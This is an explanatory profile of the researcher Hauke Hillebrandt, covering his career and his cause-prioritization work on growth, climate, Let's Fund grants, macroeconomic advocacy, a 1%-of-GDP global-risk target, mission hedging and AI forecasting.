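# Hauke Hillebrandt on longtermist priorities and the place of AI risk

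## Who Hauke Hillebrandt is and what it means to rank causes

Hauke Hillebrandt is an independent researcher who writes about economic development, climate policy, science funding and, more recently, artificial intelligence. He belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where a given amount of money or work will do the most good. Because donors cannot pay for everything, effective altruists compare problems such as malaria, climate change, war, pandemics and AI by how much good an extra unit of money or work would do on each. They call this cause prioritization, and Hillebrandt has done versions of it since about 2015.

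### Career

Hillebrandt came to this work from neuroscience. According to *Hauke Hillebrandt*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he studied psychology in Bremen and then took a doctorate at University College London, intending to stay in basic research. Reading about the economics of science made him doubt that research was the best use of his time. He went through the nonprofit's list of recommended careers and applied to German members of parliament, consulting firms, a tech start-up and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre, an Oxford organisation that then housed several of the movement's projects, accepted him.

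Hillebrandt was Director of Research at Giving What We Can, a community whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Giving What We Can (2014) advertised the job in November 2014, seeking someone to find the charities that best relieve extreme poverty and advise members on where to give. In the discussion under a fundraising appeal the next spring, Giving What We Can (2015) reported that it had "finally found a great candidate" in Hillebrandt. Hutchinson (2016), in *Giving What We Can's 6 monthly update*, still lists him as director in February 2016 and says he spent November re-evaluating the recommended charities, after which the recommendations stayed the same.

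It is less clear when this job ended. In July 2016 the Centre merged Giving What We Can with three of its other teams, and MacAskill (2016) explained in *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* that the research arm would now advise major donors. Hillebrandt seems to have moved into this work, since his Center for Global Development profile gives his old title as Director of Research and Philanthropic Advisor. It also credits him with leading a team that wrote reports for the former British prime minister Gordon Brown. The Centre closed the advising project a few months later. Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, February 2017* (2017) gives the new employers of two of the advisers but leaves Hillebrandt out, so it is only an inference that he left around then.

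He then joined the European arm of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, as a research associate working on trade policy and on an annual index of rich countries. With four others, he co-wrote *The Commitment to Development Index* (Robinson, Käppeli and colleagues, 2018), which explains how the index works. It scores 27 governments on seven kinds of policy that affect poor countries. Aid is one of the seven, and trade, migration and arms exports also count.

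The paper came out in September 2018. By 25 October he had left the think tank, according to *Announcing*, the post in which he and a software engineer launched Let's Fund. The site researched science and policy projects and asked the public to pay for the best of them. Its grants went to a campaign for better scientific publishing and to a climate policy programme. He worked on Let's Fund full-time from early 2019, according to its annual review of December that year. In the discussion of its next review, in February 2021, he wrote that he was putting fundraising aside in favour of research.

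Hillebrandt's independent work has no single start date. He was still publishing evaluations of the old grants in 2023 and 2024, and Sidestack's directory entry *Hauke Hillebrandt* records that the site's newsletter became his personal one. In his current profile, he calls himself "an independent researcher working on AI and other EA [effective altruism] topics".

### What a Forum post is worth

That profile is on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, where he has published much of his work since 2019. Anyone with an account can post there without approval from an editor or referee. Readers vote posts up or down, which the site totals as points, and discuss them in the comments. Hillebrandt's posts range from one-minute links to a 31-minute essay on economic growth, which drew 442 points and 197 comments. A six-minute post on mergers among AI companies drew 9 points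 and one comment. Points reflect how many readers liked a post, which depends a good deal on how many already cared about the subject.

Hillebrandt has also published peer-reviewed research. *Effective Altruism*, the University of Oxford's notice for a talk he gave, mentions several of his papers on modelling brain scans and on behavioural game theory.

Forum readers check posts publicly after publication, and their criticism can be sharp. One reader of the December 2019 review asked how Hillebrandt had arrived at a net present value of about $238,000 for his organisation. He had calculated it as a business would, subtracting the $40,000 spent from the roughly $300,000 raised a year later and discounting the difference at 5%. The reader answered that a government economist would also count the donations as a cost, since the donors had given up the money. Hillebrandt agreed that a calculation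 for society as a whole would be best, but defended his own as a fair approximation, assuming the donors would otherwise have spent the money on luxuries or weak charities. The figure stayed in the post with the objection in the comments below, whereas a referee might have insisted on a change.

In the same discussion, he said that his bar for publishing the research behind a fundraising campaign is "substantially higher" than for a Forum post, and that he asks many people to review such research first. He sometimes leaves out hedges on the Forum for clarity, so a flat assertion in one of his posts is weaker evidence of a settled view than the same assertion in a campaign report. When a reader asked what the growth essay had achieved within the movement, he pointed to roughly 10,000 views and 26 "citations", meaning links from other Forum posts. These figures are signs of attention within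 one community, but they do not show that the essay was right.

### Scale, tractability, neglectedness

Effective altruists usually split the comparison of causes into three factors and multiply them:

**good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness**

- Scale is the good done for each percent of the problem that someone solves.
- Tractability is the percent of the problem solved for each percent by which resources grow.
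- Neglectedness is the percent by which resources grow for each extra dollar.

With these definitions, multiplying the fractions gives good done per dollar. "Percent of the problem solved" cancels because it is on the bottom of the first fraction and the top of the second. "Percent by which resources grow" also cancels.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The world loses a million healthy years of life to disease A every year, and 200,000 to disease B. It spends $1 billion a year on A and $20 million on B. For each disease, 1% more money solves 0.1% of the problem. A donor has $1 million.

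| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained per 1% of the problem solved | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Percent of the problem solved per 1% more money | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Percent more money from the donor's $1 million | 0.1 | 5 |
| Healthy years gained from the donor's $1 million | 100 | 1,000 |

A is five times larger than B but scores ten times lower. The donor's million would barely change A's budget but would add substantially to B's. When tractability is equal, as it is here, the formula reduces to the size of the problem divided by the money already going to it. If B were ten times harder to make progress on, that would cancel its advantage and the two would tie.

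The answer also holds only at the margin, meaning for the next dollar. If other donors follow and B's budget doubles, the next million raises it by 2.5% instead of 5%, which halves B's advantage. Ranking B first therefore depends on current funding, and the ranking can change even if both diseases stay the same.

Tractability is the factor people can argue about longest. For a disease, they can learn from trials and past campaigns, but there is no such evidence for a catastrophe that has never happened. Two people's estimates can then differ by a factor of a hundred without either being able to show the other wrong.

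### The size of the future

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) uses a strong form of this view, in which those effects matter more than anything else about present actions. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally bad, irreversible outcome.

An argument about the size of the future connects the two ideas. Nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI have put the whole human future at some risk. People could lower that risk, for example by preparing for pandemics or avoiding war between great powers. Greaves and Tarsney give 10^16 as a typical low estimate of how many lives are still to come, and place about 10^8 of them in the next century. (The second number looks too small, since more than 100 million children are born every year, but raising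 it a hundredfold would not change the argument.) If the first number is right, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million lives in expectation, that is, the number of lives multiplied by the chance of saving them. If a project can achieve even that small reduction at a reasonable price, no programme that helps only people alive today can compete with it.

People can reject the argument at several points. It relies on multiplying tiny probabilities by vast numbers and acting on the product, which many people distrust. Some philosophers deny that extinction would be so bad. Greaves and Tarsney set these disputes aside and raise a different worry, that longtermists read too much into the argument. In their view, it shows that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should move considerably more resources towards these risks. But it does not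 show how quickly the returns would fall as more money came in, which is the same problem as with disease B. Even if the argument is right, they think, the case for moving more could run out at 2% of world output.

The argument also doesn't determine how to rank the risks, because humanity would lose the same future whether a pandemic or AI caused its extinction. To put AI first, someone has to claim that an AI catastrophe is more likely, that work on it reduces the risk more, or that fewer people are doing that work.

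Hillebrandt is on record as sympathetic to longtermism. Let's Fund's 2019 review states a goal of making "long-termist" giving to science and policy normal, in preference to more traditional charity. Hillebrandt lists longtermism and global catastrophic risks among his subjects in an older version of his profile, but neither statement ranks one risk above another.

Work on AI risk divides into AI safety and AI governance. AI safety is technical work to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm, such as developing a training method that makes a model less likely to deceive its users, or a test that catches it when it does. AI governance is the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, such as a rule that a company must run that test before it releases a model. The rule depends on safety researchers developing the test, and without the rule companies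 could skip it. But safety and governance call for different people. A researcher who has spent years on trade policy and country indices has a much more obvious way into governance than into engineering. People also use the labels loosely. Hillebrandt titled a 2023 post "The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety", though its subject, a statement by governments, belongs to governance.

### Ranking a cause and writing about it

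The list of things a researcher has written doesn't reliably show how he ranks causes, because the most important problem in the world can still be a poor subject for a particular person in a particular year. If a thousand people are already writing about AI, even someone who thinks AI is the more serious problem may conclude that the next essay on economic growth would do more good than the next essay on AI. This reasoning applies the three-factor formula to how one writer spends his time.

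A researcher's job also influences what he writes about. Giving What We Can's page *Hauke Hillebrandt* lists two articles from his time there, one on how many malaria cases bednets have prevented and one on typical incomes around the world. His employer wanted to know how to relieve extreme poverty, so those titles don't establish that he thought malaria more pressing than nuclear war.

His climate work is the clearest case, because he discussed the gap himself. He chose the subject partly for convenience, since he already had climate research from his think tank years when Let's Fund launched. In the discussion under Let's Fund's 2019 review, he wrote that he had also chosen campaign topics partly because the public could readily understand them, and that harder topics might be more neglected and so more effective. He then quoted his own climate report, which asked people to give to climate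 policy. The report puts the expected losses from pandemics at about the same size as those from climate change and adds that other funders neglect pandemics more. That is an argument for prioritizing pandemics, unless they are much less tractable.

Intentions also don't always lead to publications. The same review lists possible topics for his next campaign: growth in poor countries, the risk of war, AI governance, or some other global catastrophic risk. The essay on growth appeared two weeks later, but his first Forum post with AI in its title came almost four years after that. Counting titles in 2021 would therefore have missed his interest in AI governance.

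To compare his organisation with a charity that hands out cash, Hillebrandt assumed in that review that the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on the far future, does about 33 times as much good per dollar as the movement's fund for global development. The figure came from a survey of the movement's leaders. He introduced it with an "if" and warned that the result was "likely wrong in many ways". His calculation therefore used a ranking that put the far future well ahead of global poverty, but he did not assert that ranking. Because the fund is for the far future in general, readers cannot infer from the figure where he would have ranked AI.

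## Why he favours funding policy and research over direct services

Hillebrandt's highest-scoring Forum post, *Growth and the case against randomista development* (Halstead and Hillebrandt, 2020), is about global poverty. He and John Halstead, another researcher in the movement, argue that donors who want to reduce poverty should pay researchers and advocates to push for policies that make a whole country richer, rather than pay for services such as bed nets or cash for poor families. They write for donors who focus on people alive now, so their argument isn't longtermist and doesn't rank AI. It still illustrates Hillebrandt's method of multiplying a very large benefit by a small chance of causing it.

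### Growth and the randomistas

Randomista development favours interventions that randomised trials can test. In a trial, researchers pick at random who receives, say, deworming pills, and later compare those people with the rest. In 2018, GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, moved $161 million to charities with this kind of evidence. Nobody can run the same test on a country's trade policy, and Halstead and Hillebrandt think the options donors have been choosing from exclude the best ones.

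They make the modest claims that economists have given plausible arguments for promoting growth and that effective altruists should look into those arguments. They also make the bolder claim that about four person-years of research would find ways of giving that are substantially better than donating to GiveWell's top charities.

Halstead and Hillebrandt begin with the close link between welfare and income. One measure of welfare, which combines consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality, correlates with income per person at 0.96 across countries. Direct aid explains very little of the gap between rich and poor countries; more deworming is not the reason Danes are richer than Ugandans. In a survey of 4,000 people in three Indian states, only three respondents credited a charity with their escape from poverty, though Halstead and Hillebrandt accept that people may overlook help they received.

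This argument is weaker for a donor, because a programme may have had little effect on history only because little was spent on it, and still do a lot of good per dollar. Halstead and Hillebrandt concede that good value doesn't follow from the importance of growth.

Their next argument is the track record. They say human welfare has improved more since 1950, a period in which governments and economists deliberately tried to speed up development, than in all earlier history. They see no reason to switch strategy. But the same period also had disasters, and they estimate that the 20 largest growth accelerations brought gains of $30 trillion while the 20 largest slowdowns brought losses of $35 trillion.

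The third argument is about cost-effectiveness and relies heavily on the work of the Oxford economist Lant Pritchett. His benchmark is the Graduation approach, which gives very poor families training, assets and other support. Trials suggest that it returns about $1.60 per dollar, so $1 billion spent in Ethiopia would add $16 per person. China's growth after 1977 was worth $14 trillion. Halstead and Hillebrandt estimate that the world's economists cost $300 billion over 50 years. If those economists did nothing except make China's change of policy 4 percentage points more likely, they still did more good per dollar than the Graduation approach.

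That is an average for a whole profession, but a donor needs to know the return on one grant. Pritchett's example is an Indian think tank that the Ford Foundation supported before India's economic reforms. He asks readers to suppose the grant was $36 million and guess how much difference it made. Halstead and Hillebrandt's draft, *Growth and the case against randomistas*, gives the full calculation under two sets of assumptions, one favouring growth and the other favouring charities backed by trials.

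| | Favours growth | Favours trial-backed charity |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the growth episode | $3,572 billion | $455 billion |
| Chance that the grant creates the think tank | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that the think tank causes the episode | 10% | 1% |
| Expected gain | $178.6 billion | $455 million |
| Return per dollar on the grant | 4,961 | 13 |
| Return per dollar on the rival programme | 1.7 | 5.4 |
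| Advantage of growth | 2,918 times | 2.4 times |

Growth comes out ahead in both columns, but its advantage is about 1,200 times smaller in the second. The two probabilities account for a factor of 50, the smaller growth episode for about 8, and the better alternative for about 3. The result therefore depends mostly on the two probabilities, which Pritchett offered as suppositions. The table also omits the chance that the think tank's advice makes a country poorer.

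Some economists deny that anyone knows how to cause growth. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for their work with randomised trials, argued this in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. They wrote that governments should avoid hyperinflation and Soviet-style planning, which hardly any still need to be told, but that there is no accepted recipe for growth beyond that. Experts do know how to reduce child deaths, and some very poor countries have done it without growing fast.

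Halstead and Hillebrandt answer mostly by quoting Pritchett. China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia changed their policies after reading the evidence, and growth then sped up. Luck is unlikely to explain all four cases. Venezuela's leaders ignored economists' warnings, and the economy slumped as predicted. Advice can be worth having even if it often fails, just as many common medicines are worth taking though they help only a third of patients.

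This is a good reply to anyone who thinks economists never make a difference, but a weaker one to Banerjee and Duflo, who agree that dropping terrible policies helps but doubt that many are left to drop. One commenter made the same point and added that the obstacles now are local implementation and politicians who don't want to change. Another, a Brazilian living in Chile, wrote that Chileans were protesting against growth-friendly policies and would see foreign advocates as "greedy gringos". Halstead and Hillebrandt leave open whether the next dollar does more good in growth advocacy, because that depends on what there is to fund.

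### Climate change against global development

Three months earlier, Hillebrandt had compared two causes in *Global development interventions are generally more effective than climate change interventions* (2019). To put them in a common unit, he used the social cost of carbon, which is the damage in dollars from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. He took $417 from a study that added up the damage country by country, then adjusted for a dollar doing more for a poor person than for a rich one.

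Economists often model this with a number called η (eta). If one person consumes *k* times as much as another, an extra dollar is worth 1/*k*^η as much to the richer one. Estimates of η usually fall between 1 and 2. In Hillebrandt's spreadsheet, a dollar for the poorest people is worth about 120 times as much as a dollar for a typical American if η is 1, and 13,610 times as much if η is 2.

Take a weight of 100 to keep the sums easy. The $417 of damage then matters as much as $4.17 in the hands of the poorest. A charity that prevents a tonne of emissions for $1 does about four times as much good as handing out cash, and one that needs $10 does less than half as much. Hillebrandt ran three scenarios:

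| | Least favourable to climate work | Middle | Most favourable to climate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost of carbon | $17.70 | $417 | $8,050 |
| Weight on a poor person's dollar | 13,610 | 1,260 | 120 |
| Cost of preventing a tonne | $232 | $10 | $0.02 |
| Development work, relative to cash | 17.5 | 7.95 | 0.83 |
| Climate work, relative to development work | 0.0000003 | 0.0042 | 4,041 |

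Hillebrandt concluded from the middle column that development is generally a better use of money. The post originally had the opposite conclusion and title, but he changed both after correcting an error.

The outer columns differ by a factor of more than ten billion. The cost of preventing a tonne of emissions contributes most to this gap, falling from $232 for capturing carbon from the air to two cents for lobbying against deforestation. So in the scenario where climate work comes out ahead, the donor is funding policy work. Hillebrandt admits that comparing lobbying with cash transfers may be unfair, and that development policy might also do 100 times as much good as cash.

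With so much uncertainty, the result also depends on the averaging method. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours built a rival model in the comments, using ranges instead of single values. In his model, climate work came out about 80 times better than global health, even though his single best guesses favoured global health. Averages over very wide ranges depend heavily on the extreme cases, which probably explains the reversal. Hillebrandt told commenters that he meant his own model as a starting point for comparing particular charities, although the title makes a general claim.

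Dividing the whole $417 by the income weight treats the damage as if people in rich countries suffered all of it, but Hillebrandt expects the poorest to suffer most. In a 2024 evaluation for Let's Fund, he put the social cost of carbon at about $100, but thought that giving more weight to poor people's losses could instead raise it above $4,000. He still judged cash to be about twice as effective as extra research spending in general.

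Other researchers' comparisons have also been more favourable to climate, so the 2019 ranking is fragile. *Review of Climate Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, by another Forum member, applies fixes to the 2019 model and finds the rainforest charity Cool Earth 1.15 times as effective as global health work, with a range as wide as Hillebrandt's. Rethink Priorities' *Can Climate Change Be More Cost-Effective than the Best GHD Interventions?* identifies conditions under which climate donations may look better than global health and development (GHD) donations.

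### What Let's Fund paid for

Let's Fund's largest grant went to climate policy. Hillebrandt expects emerging economies to produce 75% of emissions by 2040, so rich countries will achieve little by cutting only their own. If they make clean energy cheap, other countries will adopt it. That makes clean energy research a global public good, something that benefits all countries whether or not they pay for it, so that each is tempted to leave the cost to others. (He has also proposed that countries agree to spend a fixed share of GDP on such goods.)

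About 2,000 donors together gave more than $1 million through Let's Fund to the Center for Clean Energy Innovation, part of a Washington think tank. In September 2020 the Center published a plan for American energy research, which John Kerry endorsed. When Kerry became President Biden's climate envoy, one of the Center's researchers joined his staff. In 2021 Congress approved about $42 billion for clean energy research, development and demonstration projects.

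Hillebrandt assumed that the Center had moved between 0.1% and 10% of such increases from subsidies to research, and he thinks research prevents far more emissions per dollar. His model gives about half a billion tonnes of emissions prevented, at a cost of 0.2 cents per tonne. If the donors claim only a tenth of the credit, their cost is 2 cents per tonne.

The figure for the Center's influence is a guess. One reader noticed that it averaged 5% in one version of the model and 0.4% in another, and Hillebrandt agreed that this was "the weakest part of the analysis". At 0.4%, the donors' cost rises to roughly 25 cents per tonne, which is still very cheap. A second reader objected that most of the new money went to demonstration projects, so Hillebrandt couldn't assume it would bring the same returns as earlier research. A third thought the model crude but the grant excellent, because the Center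 had helped write the government's blueprint and needed the money. The timeline supports that account of the Center's role, but it doesn't show what Congress would have done without the Center.

A smaller grant, of about $80,000, paid the psychologist Chris Chambers to promote Registered Reports. Scientists using this format submit their question and method to a journal before they have results, and the journal commits to publishing whatever they find. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of revealing a simple cure for depression. Scientists normally have little reason to run it, because it will probably fail and they won't be able to publish the result. With a Registered Report, they can publish even if it fails. Hillebrandt reports in *What was the impact of your donation?* (2023) that more than 300 journals had adopted the format, including *Nature*.

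In a tweet that Let's Fund reproduced, Chambers thanked the donors for some of his "most useful and flexible funding". But Registered Reports were already spreading. According to Chambers (2019), 3 journals offered them at the end of 2013, 88 in 2017 and 154 in 2018, the year Let's Fund launched. *Nature* initially offered them only in cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences, according to Cambridge Neuroscience's *Nature welcomes Registered Reports* (2023). The grant may well have sped up adoption, but Hillebrandt doesn't estimate by how much.

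### When the lever moves the wrong way

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist projects, had paid think tanks since 2014 to argue for more government spending and lower interest rates. It thought officials worried too much about inflation and not enough about unemployment. Hillebrandt endorsed the programme in August 2021. Seven months later, with American inflation near 8%, he published *Critique of OpenPhil's macroeconomic policy advocacy* (2022), arguing that the 2021 grants did harm.

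He argues that the grants help advocates make looser policy respectable. Governments then spend too much and central banks keep interest rates low for too long, so prices rise faster than wages. Voters blame the government and elect populists, by whom he mainly means Trump's Republicans, and their incompetence hurts everyone. He thinks poor countries also suffer, because investors pull money out of them when American interest rates finally rise.

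He gives three versions of the claim:

- **Very strong:** Looser policy in 2021 left most people worse off, including the poor, and will also bring populists to power.
- **Medium:** It helped the poorest 30 million Americans by more than it hurt 150 million in the middle, but the backlash from the middle will harm everyone in the longer run.
- **Weak:** It was good for all Americans economically, but voters overreact to inflation, so the Democrats will lose at least the House of Representatives and gridlock will follow.

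Even the weak version depends on the political link. Hillebrandt supports it with polls, betting markets and trade research showing that American counties facing more Chinese competition voted more Republican. A commenter replied that the president's party nearly always loses seats in midterm elections. Hillebrandt answered that inflation would make the Democrats lose more seats than usual, and cited a simple extrapolation from falling incomes that predicted they would lose over 50. They lost nine House seats, enough to lose their majority there, but kept the Senate. Trump won the presidency two years later.

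The link from grants to policy is weaker still. Congress passed Biden's stimulus in March 2021 and Open Philanthropy made the disputed grants in the middle of that year, so the grants can't have caused the stimulus. At most they delayed the turn towards tighter policy. When a reader asked for evidence of influence, Hillebrandt described a Twitter exchange in which a grantee had changed the mind of a former Obama adviser. He conceded that the effect was probably small and that the programme as a whole had probably done more good than harm. The Open Philanthropy official in charge asked whether anyone could reduce the risk of inflation without expecting more unemployment. Hillebrandt replied that they usually couldn't, but he thought the labour market in 2022 was so tight that the usual trade-off barely applied.

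Another reader wanted a longtermist analysis, but Hillebrandt preferred to judge near-term grants by their near-term effects and to decide separately how much to spend on the far future, for example on reducing existential risk. Elsewhere in the comments, he wrote that the world would probably cope with climate change and that he was "more worried about biosecurity, war, and AI".

The critique's point about leverage holds despite the doubts about this particular case. Hillebrandt calls macroeconomic policy a "very big lever" and says people who aren't confident of a good result need to do more analysis before pulling it. In the growth model's favourable column, a $36 million grant has a 5% chance of changing India's policy, and the change always adds $3.6 trillion. If the new policy could instead fail and cost as much as it might have gained, a three-in-four chance of success would halve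 the expected benefit, and an even chance would reduce it to zero. At worse odds, a more influential think tank would do more damage, whereas a failed bed net programme mostly wastes its own budget.

Halstead and Hillebrandt discussed the risk of harm in 2020 but argued that the gains since 1950 had outweighed it and that better research could prevent mistakes. In 2022 Hillebrandt called for more caution. He wanted Open Philanthropy to stop making similar grants, try to measure the damage and reconsider lobbying foreign central banks. He suggested funding academic research instead, on questions such as how much inflation is best and how unemployment insurance could steady an economy automatically.

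## How AI risk compares with other global risks

Hillebrandt doesn't seem to have published a ranking of AI against pandemics, war and climate change, or a probability for any of them. None of his Forum post titles suggests a ranking, though there could be one among his more than 400 comments there. The closest known remark is from 2022, when he said he worried more about biosecurity, war and AI than about climate change, but he didn't rank the first three. *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt, 2018) divides a budget between causes, with 60% for animal welfare, 30% for risks from advanced technology and 10% for global health, but he made those figures up to illustrate a way of investing.

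Readers can only infer where Hillebrandt would rank AI among global risks, and his proposals support different conclusions. He wants governments to spend more on global risks in general, but he also thinks people underestimate how fast AI is improving.

### One percent of GDP

In a talk posted on the Forum in November 2020, Hillebrandt proposed that countries agree to spend 1% of GDP on reducing global risks, his broad term for dangers to the whole world. He modelled this on the targets for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid and for NATO members to spend 2% of GDP on defence. He summarises the argument in his undated *List of current research projects*, saying he likes such agreements because they are large, deal with free riders, and grow with the economy.

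World military spending was $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world GDP, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets. One percent of world GDP is therefore about $1.15 trillion a year. *Rebalancing Military Spending Towards Achieving Sustainable Development* (Tian and Liang, 2025) gives 2024 figures of $2.7 trillion and 2.5%, which put one percent at about $1.1 trillion. SIPRI has since revised the 2024 share to 2.4%, which barely changes the result. The main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in aid in 2025, according to the OECD (2026), so Hillebrandt's target would raise more than six times as much.

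Suppose every dollar spent on tracking new viruses prevents $3 of damage, spread evenly among ten equal countries. A country that pays a dollar alone avoids only 30 cents of damage, so it would rather leave the cost to the others, which is the free-rider problem. If all ten pay a dollar, each avoids $3 of damage. If they agree to each contribute a fixed share of GDP, each country can pay expecting the others to pay too, and knows in advance how much it owes.

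Hillebrandt also thinks that tying contributions to GDP hedges against the risks of new technology. If AI doubled a country's GDP from $1 trillion to $2 trillion, the country's contribution would rise from $10 billion to $20 billion without a new vote, just when AI may have made the world more dangerous. He connects this to differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

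The hedge is only partial. If spending on a dangerous technology grows in line with GDP, protective spending fixed as a share of GDP grows only as fast, and spending on AI has lately grown much faster than GDP. The money could also come too late, since an engineered virus could kill millions of people without first making anyone richer. A war that halved GDP would also halve the fund.

### What became of earlier targets

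Countries can sign up to a target and then miss it for decades. According to the UK government, the UN General Assembly agreed a target in 1970 of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. In 2025, the donors that the OECD tracks gave 0.26% of their combined national income, little more than a third of the target. That was down from 0.34% a year earlier, the largest annual drop on record.

If countries met the same share of a 1% target as they do of the 0.7% aid target, it would raise about $430 billion a year. But nobody knows how much aid there would have been without the 0.7% target, so this doesn't show that a new target would bring in that much new money. Governments would also be tempted to count things they already pay for, such as flood defences and vaccine research, towards the new target.

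NATO's target eventually did better. In 2025, 22 of the alliance's 29 European members spent at least 2% of GDP on defence, according to European Pravda's *SIPRI* (2026), a news report on the institute's figures. Germany passed 2% for the first time since 1990, and Spain raised its spending by half. Tian and Liang note that NATO's members have also endorsed a new target of 5% within ten years. The obvious explanation is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, since many members had missed the 2% target for years before it. Defence spending also protects the country that pays for it, whereas most of the benefit of aid goes abroad.

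In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley give voters a reason to see global risk reduction as more like defence than aid. They set the far future aside and apply the cost-benefit analysis governments use for road safety to the lives of a country's present citizens. They estimate that a package of precautions against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost the United States at most $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, that saves 330,000 lives in expectation at about $1.2 million each, well below the roughly $10 million at which American agencies commonly value a life.

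On these numbers, America should pay even if no other country does, but Denmark shouldn't pay alone. The same package would save about 6,000 Danes in expectation, worth $60 billion at the American value per life, which is far below the cost. An agreement like Hillebrandt's would therefore matter most for small and medium-sized countries, which otherwise do best by waiting for a large one to act.

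The cost-benefit case also supports spending far less than 1% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $40 billion a year, while 1% of American GDP is roughly $300 billion. Justifying the other $260 billion would require more projects that are nearly as good. The estimate that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points is also a judgement call.

### More money when the risk grows

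Hillebrandt had already recommended something similar, called mission hedging, to private donors. It means investing so that a donor has more money if the problem they work on gets worse. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran proposed it for foundations, and Hillebrandt extended it to individual donors, careers and government budgets. A climate foundation, for example, would buy shares in oil companies. The shares would do well if the world burned more oil than expected, so the foundation would have more to spend when climate change was more serious and less when it was milder.

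Write *W* for the donor's wealth and *v* for the good that one dollar does. The expected good is

**E[Wv] = E[W]E[v] + Cov(W, v)**

The first term is average wealth times the average value of a dollar, and an ordinary investor tries to increase it by earning a high return. The second term, the covariance, is positive if the donor tends to be rich when money is most useful. A mission hedger accepts a lower first term to get a higher covariance.

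Hillebrandt illustrates this with a $1 million endowment and two equally likely futures. He measures the good done in QALYs, or years of life in full health.

| | Mild warming | Severe warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from a diversified portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit from oil shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| QALYs per $1,000 donated | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| QALYs from the diversified portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |
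| QALYs from oil shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |

For the oil shares, the first term is 35 × 55 = 1,925 QALYs, 825 fewer than the diversified portfolio produces. The covariance adds 1,125, so the hedge produces 300 more QALYs than the diversified portfolio. This is because Hillebrandt assumes that a dollar does ten times as much good under severe warming. With the same profits, the hedge would produce less than the diversified portfolio if that multiple were below four.

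In the discussion under the Forum version, Hillebrandt named AI safety and career choice as the two most promising uses of the strategy. For AI safety, donors would hold shares in AI companies and give the profits to safety work. He explained that a hedge ties a donor to one cause, and that people who worry about AI are often quite certain it is among the most pressing. This describes other people's certainty, so it is weak evidence that he ranks AI first himself.

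Hillebrandt cautions that giving a start-up its first money might create a danger that would not otherwise exist, whereas buying shares in a large listed company does little to help it, because another investor would have bought them anyway. He adds that the hedge works only if AI advances slowly enough for donors to sell their shares and spend the proceeds in time. A problem can also get so bad that money stops helping, and the shares would then pay out most when donations could do little good.

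Michael Dickens, who researches how altruists should invest, modelled the AI case in 2022. He found that a hedge usually does worse than a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money, partly because AI shares follow AI progress only loosely. He expected a simple basket of them to have a correlation with progress of at most 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation a hedge needs depends on how unpredictable AI progress is. If the growth rate of progress has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a correlation of 0.25 is enough for the hedge to beat the global market portfolio, but at 10 points it takes 0.5. He was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not shift their next dollar into a hedge.

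Dickens admitted that he had little justification for his assumptions about how the value of a dollar changes as AI improves. His data are also old. In 2022 AI was a small part of the business of companies like Google, so their shares may follow AI progress more closely now, which would help the hedge. But *When to diversify*, another Forum essay, warns donors against concentrating their investments in the same companies as other donors in the movement, and this problem may have grown too. If AI booms, all of them become rich at once and the best safety projects get all the funding they can use. An extra dollar then does less good just when each donor has more dollars, which shrinks the covariance and could make it negative.

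### Moravec's law

Hillebrandt's most direct argument for spending more on AI is about forecasting. It starts from the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* gives the example of computers, which could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at picking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

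In *List of current research projects*, Hillebrandt argues that most of the brain's computing power is used for seeing and moving. Some animals have brains with as much computing power as ours but can't reason as we do, while others with much smaller brains have some higher abilities. He infers that human-level reasoning doesn't need much computing power. People assume it does because reasoning feels difficult, so they overestimate how long machines will take to master it.

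Hillebrandt proposes what he calls Moravec's law, which says that automating physical tasks such as driving always takes longer than people expect, while automating cognitive tasks never takes as long as they expect, even if they allow for the law. He adds that if he is right, the world might be underinvesting in AI governance and safety. His draft is undated, but it mentions the language model GPT-3, so he wrote it in 2020 or later.

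The law is a claim about forecasts, and the record of forecasts on cognitive tasks supports Hillebrandt. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Todd was more bullish than most but still predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult maths test, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. The following month, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, until then a central open problem about which calculations computers can do efficiently. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that a specialist who had spent years on the problem called the construction completely new.

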